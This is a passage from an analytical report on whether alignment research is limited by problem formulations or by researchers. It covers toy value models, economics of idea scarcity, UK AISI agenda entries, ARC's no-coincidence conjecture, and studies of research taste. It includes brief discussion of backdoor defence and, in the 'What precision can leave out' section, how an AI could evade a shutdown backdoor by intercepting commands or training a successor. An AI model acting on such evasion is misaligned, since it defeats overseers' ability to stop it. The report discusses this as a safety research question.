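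If teams cannot tell good formulations from bad ones, each gets a formulation of average value, which is 1. Another team therefore adds 1. Another average formulation adds nothing, however small the surplus of formulations, because any team that takes it gives up one that was just as good on average. Real teams fall somewhere between choosing blindly and ranking perfectly. Suppose that in the field with 60 formulations, the teams' ranking is right with some probability and otherwise no better than chance. If that probability is below about 61%, another team adds more than another formulation, so the advantage of formulations in this field depends on reasonably good selection.

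**The new formulation may repeat an old one.** If there is an even chance that it does, its value in the field with 200 formulations falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Repetition among the old formulations raises its value instead. If the 200 are really 100 different ones, each listed twice, another new one adds 0.50 and another team adds 0.69, so most of the gap between the two disappears. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Jones raises the same problem for inventions that share many ingredients and so tend to be good or bad together. He leaves it for future work but expects his results to hold if the resemblance fades quickly, because a block of similar ideas can then be treated as one. For alignment, this means counting families of similar problems rather than individual ones.

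**The author has better taste than average.** Suppose the author's formulations are on average twice as good as the existing ones. In the field with 200 formulations, each then has an even chance of making the cut instead of one in four, and those that make it exceed the cutoff by 2 instead of 1. The value of one more formulation therefore quadruples, from 0.25 to about 1. If the author's formulations are about 2.4 times as good as average, one more adds as much as another team. It is therefore risky to apply an estimate for the average formulation to a particular person.

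**The formulation brings in new teams.** In the field with 200 formulations, a new one has to bring in about 0.8 of a team on average to be worth as much as one more team. It could have a four in five chance of attracting one team, or a one in ten chance of attracting eight. This assumes that the newcomers work on the best formulation available. If they will work only on the problem that attracted them, and it is of average value, each team adds 1 instead of 1.38. The formulation then has to be better than average or attract more people. Finding out whether precise problems really attract outsiders would take data from outside the model.

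**Teams can share some formulations.** At the extreme, all 50 teams could work on the single best formulation and each would get its full value. If values are exponentially distributed, another formulation would still add 0.25, because it has a 1 in 201 chance of becoming the new best and all 50 teams would benefit. But another team would now add the value of the best formulation, which is 5.9. With the heaviest tail (a = 1.1), sharing reduces the value of another formulation from 2.5 teams to less than a quarter of one. Teams would presumably get in each other's way well before all 50 were working on one problem, so the truth is somewhere between no sharing and full sharing. A heavy tail is therefore a good argument for new formulations only if the best existing problems can't usefully occupy many more people.

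**The field lasts more than a year.** If each team finishes one formulation a year and nobody writes new ones, 200 formulations will keep 50 teams busy for four years. In the first three years, the teams have time for 150 projects. One more formulation at the start would then add 0.75, while one more team for one of those years would add only 0.29. The list of 200 therefore supports the objection over one year but counts against it over three. In practice new problems keep arriving, so the answer depends on whether good ones arrive faster than teams can use them.

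### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have also tried to measure how much progress a researcher produces. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth rate of a measure of technology by the effective number of researchers working to improve it. For example, the density of computer chips has kept doubling at about the same pace, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also reports their finding that yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

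These figures don't show whether new problem formulations have become scarce, because the researchers they count both formulate and execute. An engineer who spends five years getting a known design to work in a factory counts the same as one who thought of the design. In the model, output per team is 2.4 in the field with 200 formulations and 1.2 in the field with 60, so a fall in output per researcher could mean that formulations have become scarce relative to teams, and therefore more valuable. It could just as well mean that each problem now takes more work. If formulations are harder to find, the extra effort of finding each one partly offsets its extra value.

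Proportional growth is also a disputed measure. The OECD notes in its account of the debate that a constant supply of research effort has not produced constant proportional increases in chip density or corn yields, among other measures. But in proportional terms, going from one million transistors on a chip to two million counts the same as going from one thousand to two thousand. Someone who cares about absolute improvements might see researchers becoming more productive over the same period.

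Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the title's claim more directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen on average, but firms' growth had fallen after allowing for growth in their patents. According to Asterisk, the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar has tripled since 1977. Asterisk attributes the fall in growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding firms with better technology. For instance, a new seed variety doesn't raise crop yields if farmers don't buy it.

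Patents are not formulations either, because they usually cover solutions, so counting them measures formulation and some of the execution together. But alignment research, like the unsold seed, can fail to have an effect because of something that happens after it is finished, such as no AI company adopting the method. Neither calculation can be repeated for alignment now, because the field has no agreed measure of progress like transistors per chip.

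Karnofsky's *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* compares innovation to mining, in that innovators find ideas sooner than somebody else eventually would have. If a formulation will be useful for ten years and another person would have written it two years later, its author has added roughly a fifth of its value. The same reasoning applies to experiments that another team would have run, so the comparison does not by itself favour execution. It does count against formulations that are far ahead of their time, since an idea that sits unused for years could have come later at no loss. Karnofsky himself thinks the main remedy for stagnation is more people trying to have ideas, or AI that has the same effect.

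### Weitzman's argument that processing is the limit

The closest argument in economics to the objection is in Weitzman (1998). *Recombinant Growth* treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and argues that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn a glut of possible ideas into usable ones. This is a theoretical model of a whole economy, not a measurement.

Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with a hypothetical 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers gain 49 new ideas, which can in turn combine with each other and with the first 100. That makes 6,076 new pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. By round five there are 1.6 million pairs to test, and by round six, 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the US economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year. In round five, testing every pair would take less than a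 tenth of the economy, and more ideas would mean more progress. From round six, there are more pairs than anyone can test, so another idea makes no difference.

In Weitzman's argument, ideas can be scarce early on, but they stop being scarce once a field has accumulated enough of them. A field with hundreds of researchers could be at either stage.

An extra idea becomes worthless in Clancy's example because researchers can only find out whether a pair works by testing it. Whichever pairs they choose, 1% will succeed, just as in the case where teams choose formulations blindly. In Jones's version, a larger pool does help, because people can quickly discard most bad combinations and focus on the promising ones, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. Clancy also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which people get worse at sorting through ideas as the pool grows,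 until adding more no longer helps. Weitzman's conclusion therefore applies to alignment only to the extent that researchers cannot judge formulations before working on them.

Weitzman's argument also depends on what he counts as an idea. His example is Edison's search for a light bulb filament, which involved trying thousands of materials. The materials were plentiful, but they were candidate answers to a single problem. Raw worries about alignment, such as the worry that a very capable AI could fool the people supervising it, may well be as plentiful as Edison's materials. But what Weitzman calls processing would include turning such a worry into a well-posed problem, one precise enough that a competent stranger could start on it and others could tell whether the stranger had solved it. His argument then supports the claim that rough ideas are plentiful, but it also implies that much of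 the work of formulation is scarce.

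## Checking whether a listed problem is ready to be worked on

If rough ideas are plentiful but turning them into well-posed problems is slow, the number of problems on a published list matters less than how many of them a newcomer could start on. The objection's second premise depends on enough of them being ready. Anyone can check this by reading the entries, once "ready" is defined.

### Worries, research questions and well-posed problems

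People state problems at roughly three levels of precision. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an AI model behave differently, give an example of each:

- A worry is something that might go wrong. A model could behave well in every test and then cause harm when it meets a trigger that nobody thought to test.
- A research question asks for knowledge that would help with the worry. For instance, when can developers defend a model against backdoors?
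- A well-posed problem specifies what would count as an answer. For instance, find a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but cannot efficiently learn from examples.

All three are in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The third relies on technical definitions of defending and learning, so only the meaning of "natural" is open to much dispute.

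Five checks help to tell whether a problem has reached the third level and is worth starting on:

1. Terms: the statement, or a paper it cites, defines every important term.
2. Test: experts who disagree about the best approach would still agree on whether a given answer solves the problem.
3. First step: a competent stranger can see something specific to try.
4. Failed attempts: the proposer lists what people have tried and why it failed.
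5. Stakes: the proposer argues that a solution would matter for safety.

The first three make a problem well-posed. The fourth saves newcomers from repeating old mistakes and suggests that somebody has tried to find flaws in the problem statement. The fifth is included because a well-posed problem can still be pointless, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even.

### Twelve entries from one list

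The table applies the first four checks to the first subproblem under each heading of UK AISI's page on complexity theory, and under each of the first four headings of UK AISI's *Learning Theory*. The marks are this report's judgements, not UK AISI's, and another reader would change some of them.

| Subproblem | Terms | Test | First step | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce one factor in the cost of a debate protocol, or show that nobody can | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
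| Tell when pieces of evidence are independent in practice | No | No | No | No |
| Find good protocols for training a "prover" | No | No | No | No |
| Find safety settings that fit a model of small circuits calling heuristic functions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Find useful formal definitions of honesty | No | No | Yes | No |
| Restrict an AI's choice among solutions so that it cannot pick a harmful one | No | No | Yes | Yes |
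| Improve formal notions of defence against backdoors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the post it cites |
| Develop and examine models of how training unfolds | No | No | Yes | No |
| Explain when apparent alignment fails to carry over to new situations | No | No | No | No |
| Detect whether a model in training is at a local minimum | Yes | No | No | No |
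| Remove planted backdoors with newer kinds of adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the twelve problems pass the first three checks, and two of those also pass the fourth. All twelve pass the fifth, because UK AISI explains under every heading why the topic matters. Most entries suggest something to try, but few make it clear when to stop. A problem can be well-posed without being a theorem. For the one in the last row, the share of planted backdoors that a method removes is a good test.

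Even if these twelve entries were a random sample, finding three ready would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If a quarter of the 500 problems on the three lists counted earlier were ready, that would be about 125 problems, too few for 600 researchers in teams of three. But this estimate could be far off. The list on testing AI models is meant for newcomers, so a larger share of its problems is probably ready than on these two pages of theory. The first subproblem is also not always the best one. Under backdoors, the fourth is much more precise.

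UK AISI presents its agenda as unfinished in *Our priority research areas*. It explains that some topics have more detail because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more, and that it plans to bring the others up to the same level. One heading, on entirely new approaches to alignment, has no subproblems.

A loosely specified problem can still be worth working on, but whoever takes it on will have to formulate it first. For example, a researcher who wants good protocols for training a prover must decide what "good" means. Sometimes UK AISI explicitly asks for this work, as when it describes the hypothesis that adding rules to a debate excludes false arguments faster than true ones and asks the reader to formalise it before testing it. So a researcher who follows the usual advice to pick an existing problem may still spend much of the year formulating it.

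### From a worry to a conjecture

One of the well-posed entries, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, shows how much work it can take to turn a worry into a well-posed problem. Suppose a neural network has never done a certain terrible thing in testing, but has too many possible inputs to test them all. If it really never does the terrible thing, is there a reason that someone could find by looking inside the network? Or could it be a coincidence of the network's billions of parameters, with no explanation shorter than checking every input?

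Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that whenever a surprising mathematical statement turns out to be true, there is a reason why, provided the statement is natural enough. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for a bias. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation.

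Nobody can prove or refute this principle, because "surprising" and "reason" are undefined. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) replaces it with a conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into another string of the same length and never turns two different inputs into the same output. A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. An output ending in n zeros represents the terrible thing.

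The conjecture is that there is a checking program, V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The length of the advice must be limited in the same way. The advice takes the place of the "reason" in Gowers's principle.

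### Why property P would be an outrageous coincidence

With n = 20, the circuit works on 60 bits. The last 20 input bits are zeros and the other 40 can be anything, so there are 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each output has a 1 in 2^20 chance of ending in 20 zeros, or about one in a million. We should therefore expect about a million counterexamples to P. The chance that there are none is about e^(−2^20), which has some 455,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

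Although there are many possible circuits, it is very unlikely that any of them has P by luck. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, which makes 8,000 gates for n = 20. There are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to build such a circuit, and the expected number of these with P by luck is less than 10^−385,000.

Some circuits do have P, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones, so its output never ends in zeros. The calculation misses this circuit because it treats every circuit as a random shuffle, but this one has an obvious structure. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure that explains why it has P, and that short advice is enough to identify this structure.

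If the second condition covered all circuits without P instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That is roughly the claim that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none, and most complexity theorists doubt it. The 99% condition allows V to wrongly accept some circuits, as long as they are rare.

### What ARC tried first

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) had already tried to make this kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. People often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone shows otherwise, as in the calculation for n = 20. They left open the problem of finding a general method that accepts sensible uses of this assumption but not spurious ones. An appendix describes a simple version that turned out to be inadequate.

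ARC's first version of the no-coincidence conjecture was about ordinary circuits that take n bits and return one, and the surprising property was that the circuit always returns 1. This version failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit return the same answer for almost every input once they are deep enough, so always returning 1 is not surprising. V could also satisfy the wording by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it got 1 every time, which explains nothing and doesn't need the advice.

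The second version used circuits that take 2n bits and return n, and the surprising property was that a circuit never returned all zeros. Running a few inputs no longer works as a check, because a random function returns all zeros only about once in 2^n tries. But the circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits solve that problem too, as far as ARC knows. ARC would revise the reversible version if someone found another trivial checker.

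### Asking the same question about neural networks

ARC's conjecture is about circuits, although the worry behind it was about neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) try to adapt it to networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A property is only an outrageous coincidence if a random network would almost never have it, so they first had to find out when a random network behaves like a random function.

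How similar a network's responses to two different inputs remain from one layer to the next depends on the activation function, the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the similarity fades to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over normally distributed inputs is zero. Tanh, a common activation function, meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, does not, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting that average from ReLU makes it meet the condition.

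The difference shows after a few layers. In their formula for very wide networks, if the responses to two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, it changes as follows:

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so a deep random network responds to almost every input in nearly the same way. If it doesn't do the terrible thing on one input, it probably won't on the others, so never doing it would not be a coincidence that needs explaining.

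This theorem identifies the networks for which it makes sense to ask whether the conjecture is true, but it does not settle the conjecture. Identifying those networks alone took a research paper. The result is also limited, since the networks may have to be exponentially wider than they are deep, and Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially with size, whereas for reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially.

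The October 2025 paper's own statement of the conjecture for networks also seems to contain a slip. The network takes n numbers, each +1 or −1, and returns n numbers. The terrible thing is an output in which all n are negative. There are 2^n inputs, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of such an output, so a random network has one counterexample on average. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have none. V cannot accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. The slip looks easy to repair. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk about the same work, Aaronson uses 2n input bits, which raises the expected number of counterexamples to 2^n.

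### Whether anyone has settled the conjecture

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, so at least one reader has found a way to start on it. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true, though Aaronson personally doubts it because a network might avoid doing something terrible for a completely inscrutable reason.

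UK AISI asks for a proof in its entry, but a proof may be impossible even if the conjecture is true. ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics could not prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. A refutation would still be decisive, and someone could propose a specific checker that survives every attempt to break it, but the "yes" for this entry's test in the table is generous.

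ARC is still betting on the informal principle. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, writes that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. The conjecture concerns only the first bet. If it is true, good advice exists, but finding it could still take too long.

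Most recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is on a different formulation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim of using a network's internal structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. For example, suppose that a catastrophe needs three independent things to happen, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get the overall risk, 10^−18, which takes about three million samples rather than the roughly 10^18 needed to observe a catastrophe.

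The Alignment Research Center (ARC) credits this more concrete goal with most of its progress in 2025, which the post describes as the fastest since 2022. One piece of the goal is now precise enough for a public contest, which ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC's earlier problem was how to get a model to report information it has but leaves out of its answers, such as that a burglar has tampered with the camera whose footage it is predicting. A visitor to ARC thought that problem made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into experiments (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025).

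### What precision can leave out

A researcher who insisted on all five checks would have skipped much of the most useful work in the field. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has publicly asked for more well-posed problems, describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. People tried things, saw what worked and wrote papers about it. The study of emergent misalignment, described earlier, likewise began with a surprising result rather than a precise question. In machine learning more generally, engineers also used batch normalisation, a standard training technique, without waiting to learn why it works so well, which is one of the questions on UK AISI's list.

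The checks probably matter less when trying something takes little time. A researcher can run a week-long experiment first and decide afterwards what question it answered, but someone who spends two years on a proof cannot work that way. Aaronson still wants theory because he fears that methods with only empirical support will fail when people most need them, against an AI much more capable than any they have tested.

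A precise problem statement can also fail to capture the worry that motivated it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues argued that for some kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, one can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect. Aaronson considers using such a backdoor as a safeguard, so that a secret phrase would shut down a dangerous AI. But an AI may be able to disable a backdoor it cannot detect. It could wrap itself in a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. A safeguard needs something closer to a backdoor that a model could not remove without an unacceptable loss of its own abilities, and Aaronson does not know how to define that.

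For some worries, defining the problem may be nearly all of the difficulty. Complexity theorists have theorems showing how a weak but honest checker can make a powerful, untrustworthy prover tell the truth, but these apply only to claims that someone has already stated mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that this is "like, 90% of the problem". If so, most of the work may come before a problem is well-posed, and a funder who supports only well-posed problems will never pay for it.

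The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the same trouble with its hope of detecting when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the idea seems sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. The work is mostly on hold.

### Signs that a formulation has gone wrong

These cases suggest several warning signs:

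- Someone can satisfy the wording and help nobody. ARC's first statement of its sampling goal allowed the explanation of a network to include the network's average output, so the estimator could simply copy it. ARC now requires the same explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network.
- The answer depends on a detail that has nothing to do with the worry. The deep random circuits that always give the same answer are one example, and the miscounted inputs in the network conjecture are another. ARC thinks its own conjecture could turn out to be true "for unsatisfying reasons".
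- A solution exists but nobody can find it. ARC has a second version of the sampling goal for this reason, in which finding the explanation may take no more than about as long as training the network.
- The hardest part is hidden in an undefined word. ARC requires its estimators to be "mechanistic" and admits that it has no formal definition of this. It considers the statement "formal enough to guide our research", which may be true for people who talk to one another every day but is less helpful to a stranger.
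- The proposer would carry on regardless of the answer. ARC does well here, since it says that a refutation might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction.

The first sign is the easiest to check before spending any money. A funder can ask the proposer, or preferably a sceptical colleague, to describe the least useful result that would count as a solution. If that result would still be worth having, the problem is probably worded well enough to start work.

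## Estimating how rare good formulations are

A problem statement can be precise enough to work on and still lead to a wasted year. If good formulations are rare, people who set out to write one should usually fail. Few alignment programmes have tried to produce new agendas, but one of them published an assessment of its own results. There is more evidence on whether experts can recognise a good idea before anyone has carried it out.

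### Refine's attempt to produce new agendas

Refine was a three-month incubator that the company Conjecture ran from August to October 2022. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, set out the reasoning beforehand in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that the history of science showed that many partial attempts from different angles tend to solve hard problems. He gave three reasons for the lack of new angles. Newcomers learn the field from a mentor and absorb the mentor's view of the problem. Many people wrongly believe that they must first master the whole literature, advanced mathematics or machine learning. People who start alone get almost no feedback.

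Refine therefore paid five people to develop their own ideas, with Shimi as a generalist mentor who had no agenda for them to join. The participants spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed the flaws with Shimi, and either dropped each idea or developed it further. The five were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

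Conjecture's Refine program aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi counted 0 successes among the 5 participants. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working on a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

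Shimi thinks the programme did not push hard enough towards its target, in three respects:

- He advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were too alike. A linguist or a sociologist was never likely to apply.
- Each participant was weak in at least one trait that independent research needs, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone.
- The programme should have begun with a tour of existing work and with exercises in finding holes in models of alignment.

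These explanations are plausible, but Conjecture never tested them with a second cohort. Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers with new directions, because it leaves them to work out what would solve alignment. He preferred to work on that question directly.

One commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought the score was too harsh. The commenter argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely find a genuinely new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing one. By that standard, Refine arguably scored 2 out of 5 in three months, a period the commenter also considered too short. The participants published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the five had come to understand the problem deeply.

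A sample of five gives little information about how rare new agendas are. If each participant had a one in five chance of success, all five would still fail about a third of the time. The result makes a success rate above about 45% unlikely but cannot distinguish 20% from 1%. An agenda is also much more than a single formulation, and Shimi did not count how many useful problems the 25 posts contained.

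A newer programme, the AFFINE seminar, ran near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Thirty participants looked for better ways to frame the alignment problem, and the organisers told them not to attempt anything they could make real headway on in a month. In their retrospective, the organisers report that participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They report no new formulations, though it is too early to know what the participants will produce. They also say they cannot measure what they cared about most, whether people felt free to think without worrying about output.

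### What happened when researchers carried out ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether reviewers can judge research ideas in advance. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving safety. Experts had written 19 of them and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the written ideas. Each of 43 researchers then received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing its source. They spent 103 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

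| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the experts' on every measure, but ended up scoring lower on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the model's scores fell significantly more than the experts' did.

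Reviewers of a written idea often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished paper could see whether it had and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power. The researchers' changes to the experiments explain little of the fall. For example, they dropped a planned study with human raters from six of the model's ideas, but excluding those six does not change the conclusion.

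A funder choosing between proposals needs to rank them, and the results for ranking are worse than the averages suggest. Among the experts' ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was only 0.16. Among the model's ideas it was −0.09, so a high score before execution did not predict a high score afterward. The samples are small, and with 19 ideas the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The ideas were also fairly similar, since all concerned prompting and had to be feasible within three months. Reviewers may be better at telling a hopeless agenda from a promising one.

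Expert ideas ended with an average overall score of 4, which on the reviewers' scale means a major conference would reject the paper. That fits the claim that good ideas are rare, though people might have done better work on ideas they had chosen themselves. A paper can also score low because the proposed method failed, even if the problem was worth solving.

### Whether experts can pick the better idea

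In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas with the same goal and asked which had done better in experiments reported in conference papers. Five researchers voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people guessed at random. Chance agreement is that high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers therefore probably had little shared sense of which idea would win, rather than a shared sense that was wrong.

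The results were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a much larger set. The descriptions evidently contained useful clues that the researchers missed. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and these pairs were unusually hard, so a careful grant panel might do better.

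The closest evidence from alignment measures how often researchers agree about proposals, not how the research turns out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair an estimated 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After that, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence, and on 77% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points out of five.

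Discussion evidently helps, partly because some people had misread a proposal the first time. A funder could copy this procedure cheaply. But the 77% applies only to cases with a clear favourite, and many funding decisions are between proposals of similar quality.

### Many ideas of the same kind

Language models can now produce thousands of research ideas, so we can test whether quantity helps. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the main ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with new ideas from nine models, which were given summaries of the earlier work behind each paper. The models mostly proposed connecting separate lines of work. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas, depending on the model, started from a gap between such lines, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human ideas more often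 replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had confused. The bias towards connecting things grew stronger in the two models that the study tested with extra reasoning.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets their first drafts against human ideas that had survived months of work and peer review. A researcher's first drafts may well include many vague proposals to combine two methods. Still, a list of a thousand such proposals contains far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas, so the length of a list is an even poorer guide to its value when models help to write it.

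*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared proposals written by six models with papers from 2026. The models read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. These covered the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as the papers covered one another's, and even 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap. This test could undervalue radically new agendas, because the best proposal might match no paper, but in a blind review by experts, the proposals that matched no paper did worst. Several of the models were small and cheap, so stronger models may do better.

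*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the most recent study to carry out ideas, used stronger models. Six models each read seven new papers on language technology and proposed small follow-up experiments. AI agents ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, and other models judged the results. The judges rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and only about 5% of all experiments opened a new direction. The experiments the models ranked first did no better than the ones they happened to write first. The study had no human researchers for comparison, so the results don't establish whether people would have succeeded more often.

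How rare good ideas are therefore depends heavily on what counts as good. Nearly half of these experiments were worth running, but very few opened a new direction. Refine's results look similar, with two variations on existing approaches and no radically new agenda. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that Jr. AI Scientist generated about ten ideas for each one that met a stricter test, improving on an existing method.

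### Three arguments about scarcity

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) wrote the essay mentioned earlier about why ideas feel scarce to newcomers. His own history suggests that the plentiful ideas are ones that look good at first. In high school he thought he had found a fast way to factor large numbers, and soon after college he lost a couple of thousand dollars on an investment algorithm. He concedes that most such ideas fail, so his essay is compatible with good formulations being rare. It also offers some hope of recognising them, since he says he became noticeably better at judging his own ideas after several failed.

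In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight. Suppose Alice works on ARC's earlier problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from hard problems, and that making progress on them takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc.

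If Wentworth is right, many listed problems are not worth much, and a good formulation of a hard problem would be very valuable. But his essay mostly assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, and he grants that the same selection would happen if they were the right ones. The story about Alice and Bob explains how a field could end up working on the wrong problems, but it doesn't show that this field has. The matching of agendas to problems described earlier gives mixed evidence, since some hard problems had many agendas that might help and others had almost none. ARC's own move from Alice's problem to a more concrete one could be a retreat to a problem chosen because it is easier, or it could be how people start making progress on a hard problem.

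Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for work on alignment theory, argues that four times as many skilled alignment researchers will not finish in a quarter of the time, because anyone with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. He thinks helpers can speed up such a person by perhaps a factor of two. In his toy example, every direction would take 30 years to succeed, so starting more of them saves no time.

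The example depends on every direction taking equally long, and Soares acknowledges that they differ. Suppose instead that each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. A single direction then takes 30 years on average, but the expected wait for the first success among seven independent directions is 15 years, the same as if helpers had doubled the speed of a single direction. If most directions never succeed, having several matters even more. His argument therefore gives reason to expect slow progress, but it does not show that new directions are worth little.

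Soares's observation may also apply mainly to theorists with their own vision. Many researchers took up emergent misalignment within a year, and they could build on one another's experiments. Soares might call much of that work incremental, but it shows that researchers' contributions can accumulate when they share a problem.

### Why rarity does not tell a given person to try

When good formulations are rarer, each one is more valuable, but each attempt to produce one is more likely to fail. Suppose a field has 200 formulations and 50 teams. A good formulation is worth 10 and an ordinary one is worth 1. Everyone can tell the good ones from the ordinary ones, and each team needs a different formulation. The chance that a new attempt produces a good formulation equals the share of existing formulations that are good.

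| Share of formulations that are good | One more good formulation adds | One more attempt adds, on average | One more team adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 9 | 1.8 | 1 |
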